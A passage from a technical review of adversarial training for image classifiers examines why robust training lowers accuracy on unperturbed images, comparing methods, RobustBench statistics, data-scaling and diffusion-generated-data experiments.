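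The gains in standard accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 2 points, and robust accuracy rose in all but one case. In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, RAAT barely changed standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 (87.49% to 87.54%) and CIFAR-100 (59.95% to 59.89%), but raised it by 1.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to another method, MART, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 points.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, change how training combines its objectives. They compute separate updates from unperturbed images, from attacked images, and from attacked images with the network's weights also slightly perturbed. After trying a small step along each, they choose the combination that should most improve the margins under attack. This combination usually gives the update from unperturbed images a negative weight. The total update still tends to lower the loss on those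 images, because the other two updates point partly in the same direction as the update from unperturbed images.

ExGrad raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.96% to 57.80% and robust accuracy by 1.75 points, compared with a strong existing method that also perturbs the weights. On CIFAR-10 with the larger of two networks, the same setting lowered standard accuracy from 86.13% to 85.30% and raised robust accuracy by half a point.

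### Would any regularization do the same?

Many of these methods smooth the labels, the class scores or the response to perturbations. Smoothing can reduce overfitting whatever caused the drop in accuracy, so an improvement does not confirm the theory behind the method.

Several comparisons support this objection. Consistency-AT, an older method that trains a model to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image, had 83.42% standard and 47.72% robust accuracy in the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10. RAAT was only about a quarter of a percentage point better on both, and on CIFAR-100 the two methods had the same standard accuracy.

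Averaging a network's weights over the course of training gives even higher standard accuracy, though the method isn't based on any theory of the objective. Wang and Liu list a standard accuracy of 87.66% and a robust accuracy of 52.65% for a WideResNet-34-10 with averaged weights. Adding RPAT to ReBAT, a strongly regularized method that already includes weight averaging, raised standard accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. The combination was still less accurate on unperturbed images than the network with simple averaging.

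As a control, Lee and colleagues applied the same amount of label smoothing to every example. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, this raised standard accuracy from 60.78% to 62.43%, while smoothing by difficulty raised it to 63.32%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from smoothing in general. Robust accuracy rose only when the smoothing depended on difficulty. Ye and colleagues tested whether ExGrad's gains came simply from taking larger steps, and found that step size did not fully explain them at moderate settings.

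Applying the same regularization to standard training would be a more informative test, because it would show whether the gap in standard accuracy narrows. RPAT's and RAAT's main comparisons are all between adversarially trained networks, so they cannot show this.

### Separate classes for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich do include a normally trained network with the same settings. Their method, DBAT, drops the requirement that an image and its attacked version belong to one class. A network for CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs, such as "cat" and "attacked cat", and either of these counts as "cat" in the final answer. They hope that the boundaries around unperturbed images can then stay simple. Their comparison also includes Generalist, which trains one network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones and periodically combines their weights. The results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10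 are:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.43% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| DBAT | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| DBAT, eight times the weight on attacked classes | 92.56% | 45.91% |

DBAT removes almost all of the loss of standard accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 11 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it matched the standard accuracy of standard training (96.86% compared with 96.85%), but its robust accuracy was again lower than with adversarial training (40.49% compared with 45.25%). Regularization accounts for part of DBAT's performance, since removing weight averaging and a form of data augmentation lowered its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points and its robust accuracy by 3.6 points.

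Generalist recovers more than half of the standard accuracy that ordinary adversarial training loses, and it is slightly more robust, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable with the same training images. Its standard accuracy is still 4.4 points below that of standard training.

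## Trained image networks: the size of the accuracy gap and its dependence on data

The explanations differ on whether more data would remove the loss of standard accuracy. Results from trained networks can help settle this, but papers on robust training usually compare robust networks only with each other, and measuring the loss requires a comparison with a normally trained network. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers.

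### The loss in 186 published models

For each robust model, Bunzel looked for the published standard accuracy of a normally trained network with the same architecture (a direct match). Where none existed, Bunzel used that of a related architecture (a proxy match). This gave 90 direct and 94 proxy matches and left two models unmatched. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the losses are in percentage points.

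| Dataset and attack | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, direct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy on unperturbed images less for ℓ2 attacks than for ℓ∞ attacks, mainly because the ℓ2 attacks are weaker. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

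The average loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy, as 20.21 points less accurate than its proxy. This implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A normally trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 points from direct matches avoids this problem but covers only ten models.

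Bunzel counts two robust models with higher standard accuracy than their normally trained matches, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. At least one more exists, since the most robust model in the ℓ2 group has a standard accuracy of 95.51%, 0.17 points above its proxy match. Both CIFAR-10 comparisons use proxy matches. The model with 95.51% accuracy is a WideResNet-70-16, while its proxy is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, so a normally trained WideResNet-70-16 might well have been more accurate. The ImageNet comparison uses a direct match, but Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe, although improved baselines exist.

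About a quarter of the robust models for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used additional training data, which makes the accuracy gap between robust and standard networks look smaller than it would if both used the same data.

An average over all 186 models also mixes old and new methods. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the mean standard accuracy of robust models was 84.6% for models published in 2020, 93.2% for 2023 and 91.4% for 2024. The ten most robust models in this group have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the group as a whole. The most robust models in the other three groups also have above-average standard accuracy, so standard and robust accuracy tend to rise together across published models. Larger networks and more data improve both, and the conflict between them appears when network size and data are held fixed.

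The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The methods from 2025 and 2026 described in the previous section do not narrow the accuracy gap, because their standard accuracies on CIFAR-10 are below 88%.

### Training on part of CIFAR-10

If a shortage of data causes the accuracy loss, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. In 2019 Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by training WideResNet-40-2 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to all 50,000. The adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks with ε between 1/255 and 4/255. The gap in test error on unperturbed images between adversarial and standard training shrank as the subsets grew. Every network classified all of its unperturbed training images correctly, and most of the adversarially trained ones also classified more than 98% of the attacked training images correctly, so the gap came from generalization. In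 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues concluded from the same trend that the trade-off should disappear with infinite data.

The trend supports this prediction, but the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. A difference in percentage points usually shrinks when both errors fall. On the full dataset with ε = 2/255, adversarial training raised the standard error of this network from 5.4% to 7.3%, an increase of about 36%. If it always raised the error by 36%, the difference would be 14 points on a subset where standard training has an error of 40%, and 2 points on the full dataset. The gap would then narrow as the theory predicts, but it would vanish only if the standard error went to zero. The experiments also did not include ε = 8/255, the size at which the usual loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is largest.

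### The opposite trend

In 2018, by contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. They varied the number of examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. As they added examples, the benefit faded and then turned into a loss. They took this as support for their view that the loss comes from the data distribution and persists however many examples there are.

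The experiments on the full datasets used three attack sizes for each dataset and norm. For MNIST, the sizes were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with ℓ∞ attacks, and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 with ℓ2 attacks. For CIFAR-10, they were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 with ℓ∞ attacks, and 20/255, 80/255 and 320/255 with ℓ2 attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Standard training | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
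| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 99.31% | 99.36% | 98.99% | 97.37% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 99.31% | 99.41% | 99.24% | 97.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 92.20% | 89.64% | 86.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 92.20% | 91.77% | 88.38% | 75.75% |

The loss grows with ε on both datasets, whichever norm limits the attack, so the norm does not seem to explain why the two groups found opposite trends.

Two groups found similar drops in standard accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Tsipras and colleagues found a drop of 2.1 points when they trained on equal parts perturbed and unperturbed images at ε = 2/255. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues weighted the two kinds of image equally and found a drop of 1.9 points.

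The two groups also partly agree about very small samples. With 100 images, a five-hundredth of CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate than the normal one. They left such small subsets out of their main results because the test accuracies were very low, and they acknowledge that the staircase problem does not reproduce this reversal. As the training set approached the full dataset, however, Tsipras and colleagues saw the harm appear, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw it fade. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single curve in which adversarial training helps with a tiny sample, does the most harm with a somewhat larger one, and then does less harm as the data grow.

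The choice of network may be part of the reason. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was only about half as wide, and its accuracy after standard training was 2.4 points lower. A small network may lack the capacity to fit many perturbed images, so more data could make its task harder. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because Min and colleagues found that more data can help or harm depending on the strength of the adversary.

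### MNIST and the choice of initialization

On MNIST, Tsipras et al. and Raghunathan et al. both found that adversarial training raises standard accuracy when there are few training images. Their results differ only for large samples. With all 60,000 training images and ε = 0.3, Tsipras et al. measured a loss of 1.9 percentage points, whereas Raghunathan et al. found no loss.

Raghunathan and colleagues traced the accuracy loss to training that had not converged. Adversarial training converged faster when they used Xavier initialization, which scales the random starting weights to the size of each layer. Their network had a robust accuracy of 91%, compared with 89.9% for Tsipras and colleagues, so it did not avoid the accuracy loss by being less robust. The initialization made no difference to standard training.

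This is good evidence that the reported loss on MNIST came from optimization. Optimization does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10, where Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy even though they fitted their training images. In their terms, MNIST resembles the staircase with slope zero.

### Bias and variance

Another way to examine the effect of limited data is to ask how much a network's answers depend on which examples it happened to see. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the expected squared error of a network's class probabilities on unperturbed test images into two parts:

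expected squared error = bias + variance

The variance measures how much the probabilities change from one training set to another. The bias is the squared difference between the correct answer and the average of the probabilities over many training sets. Yu and colleagues estimated both by splitting each training set in half and training a separate network on each half.

Yu and colleagues varied ε from 0 to 20/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 16/255 on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On all three datasets, the bias grew steadily with ε and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the point where networks could no longer fit all the perturbed training images, which the researchers define as a robust training error above 2%. The same pattern appeared with ℓ2 attacks and with early stopping. Early stopping lowered the variance, the smaller part of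 the error, but slightly raised the bias.

If the error is mostly bias, networks trained on different samples make much the same mistakes. This seems at first to contradict the idea that limited data cause the loss of accuracy, because textbooks usually associate small samples with high variance, in which a flexible model fits the random details of its particular sample.

But Yu and colleagues measured the bias at a fixed sample size, and such bias can disappear as the sample grows. In the staircase problem without noise, for example, every sample that contains only anchors 0 to 4 leads to the same adversarially trained curve, which predicts 4.16 at anchor 9 instead of 9. The error is entirely bias, but it disappears once the sample includes the remaining anchors. A dominant bias therefore counts against explanations based on random variation between samples, but is compatible with a training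 method that favors certain solutions and so makes the same error each time. Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a strong implicit regularizer.

Their tests of remedies support the same conclusion. Adding unlabelled images to adversarial training at ε = 8/255 substantially reduced both bias and variance, so at least part of the bias depends on the amount of data. Starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data mainly reduced the bias. Making the network wider reduced the variance but, beyond a certain width, hardly changed the bias.

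Another reason for caution is that the bias measures error in the predicted probabilities, not the number of mistakes. Suppose a network gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of 60%, whichever training set it is trained on, and divides the rest equally among the other nine. It makes no mistakes, but its squared error is 0.18, all of it bias. Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, so some of the growth in bias may not correspond to any loss of accuracy.

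Yu and colleagues also tested whether simplified models of adversarial training reproduce the rise and fall of the variance as ε grows. A common illustration draws a small box around each training point in the plane and a jagged boundary winding between the boxes. In this two-dimensional problem the variance only rose, but a 20-dimensional version reproduced the peak. Logistic regression also reproduced it on Gaussian data and on the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with 150 examples and 100 coordinates, although there the bias fell slightly before it rose. The test can rule out the two-dimensional illustration, but it cannot distinguish a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution from a shortage of data, because the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues was built to contain such a conflict and also produces the peak.

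### Millions of generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so extending the subsampling experiments requires new ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, produced them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. For CIFAR-10 they used a diffusion model trained on no outside images. They then trained WideResNet-28-10 classifiers with TRADES on a mixture of original and generated images at ε = 8/255:

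| Generated images | Highest standard accuracy during training | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 10 million | 91.25% | 64.19% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Adversarial training with a million images generated by a diffusion model raised standard accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0. The gap in standard accuracy from the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for a normally trained network of this type fell from 11.4 to 4.9 points. This is strong evidence that at least part of the original gap was avoidable. The diffusion model learned from the same dataset, and the real test images and the attack stayed the same, so the improvement came from better generalization in adversarial training.

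The plateau after a million images is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues fixed training at 400 rounds of 50,000 images. A network therefore processed 20 million images, of which at most 16 million were generated, so it could not have seen most of a set of 50 million. When they trained on 20 million generated images with larger batches and increased the number of rounds from 400 to 2,400, standard accuracy at the end of training rose from 91.45% to 92.54%. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million images.

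Adding generated images also prevented the late overfitting that Rice and colleagues had described. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by 9.1 points between its peak and the end of training, and standard accuracy fell by 2.0 points. With 500,000 or more generated images, robust accuracy stayed nearly constant. Accuracy on the training images fell as test accuracy rose, which fits the idea that adversarially trained networks memorize too much when data are scarce.

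Image quality also mattered. Wang and colleagues measured it by the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. Training with a million images with a score of 35.5 gave a standard accuracy of 88.92%, compared with 91.12% for images with a score of 1.8.

On Tiny ImageNet, generated images raised a network's standard accuracy much more when the diffusion model that produced them had learned from data outside the training set. The network's accuracy was 51.56% without generated images. It rose to 53.62% with a million images from a diffusion model trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and to 65.19% with images from one trained on the full ImageNet.

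Even with a million generated images, there was still some trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Lowering the weight that TRADES puts on robustness from 5 to 2 raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.12% to 92.46% but lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%. Raising the weight from 5 to 8 lowered standard accuracy to 90.25% without making the network more robust.

These comparisons include only adversarially trained networks. Measuring the remaining accuracy loss would also require training a network normally on the generated images, since they might improve its accuracy too. Standard self-training on unlabelled images, described earlier, raised a normally trained network's accuracy by 1.2 points, and a similar gain here would widen the remaining gap.

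*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines TRADES and up to 50 million generated images with diffusion representation alignment, a method that also uses the diffusion model itself during classifier training. It reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Scaling up, and a ceiling for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more generated data could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, showing each image only once in almost all cases. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

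loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.

They used the formula to choose the network size and trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples. It reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' best network, while its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher. A smaller network trained entirely on generated images reached 93.27% standard accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

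The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching this level would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 AI chips of the time. The formula does not predict standard accuracy, which could be anywhere from 90% to 100% when robust accuracy is 90%. It was fitted to the TRADES loss, so a positive E could come from errors on unperturbed images or from sensitivity to attacks.

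For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, the best standard accuracy has risen from 91.1% with a million generated images to 93.7% with hundreds of millions and a much larger network. It could be slowly approaching the roughly 96% that normal training reaches, or levelling off at a lower limit.

### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and the team members also classified the originals. The team members' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

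The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images, about 7% of the test set, to be invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted the image. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them.

At ε = 8/255, attacks seem to change the correct label for a noticeable minority of CIFAR-10 images, which weakens the argument from human vision that Raghunathan and colleagues use to support the finite-sample explanation. Yang and colleagues could not have detected these label changes from the distances they measured, because the altered images are not in the dataset.

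The study is small, and its participants were the researchers themselves. The images were also the hardest cases for an unusually robust network, and attacks on such networks are more likely to mislead people. The 7% counts altered images, so it does not imply an equal loss of standard accuracy. Some loss is plausible, however, because preliminary results by Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If an altered training image looks like a deer but keeps the label "horse", the network trains on a wrong example, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

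### Networks that gain standard accuracy

Adversarial training can also improve standard accuracy on large sets of photographs if robustness is not the goal. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on both ordinary images and attacked versions of them. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on harder variants of the dataset, at 6.5 points on images with corruptions such as noise and blur and 7.0 points on photographs selected because they mislead classifiers. Bigger networks generally benefited more, and the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet with AdvProp and no extra data.

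Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. They say AdvProp avoids the usual loss of accuracy because it normalizes attacked and ordinary images separately. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which shift and rescale the signals in the network according to their mean and variance in the current batch of images. Attacked images have different statistics from ordinary ones, so a shared layer has to compromise between them. AdvProp gives attacked images their own normalization layers and shares the other weights. It also uses these layers when it creates the attacks, according to *Fast AdvProp* (2022).

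The result is consistent with the trade-off because the network classifies ordinary images with the ordinary normalization layers, and training never requires it to withstand attacks in this configuration. It can keep fragile features that help on ordinary images while learning from attacked ones through the shared weights. DBAT similarly relaxes the usual requirement by giving attacked images separate classes.

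The gain also requires more computation, because creating attacks makes training much slower. *Fast AdvProp* reports that AdvProp performed far worse when shortened to 15 rounds of training.

Where networks do become robust, gains in standard accuracy are small. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, training against weak attacks on MNIST raised it by 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points, or five to ten of the 10,000 test digits. Training against rotations and translations added about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, as described earlier. In both cases the robust function is probably easy to learn, because a slightly altered digit or a shifted photograph still looks much like other members of its class.
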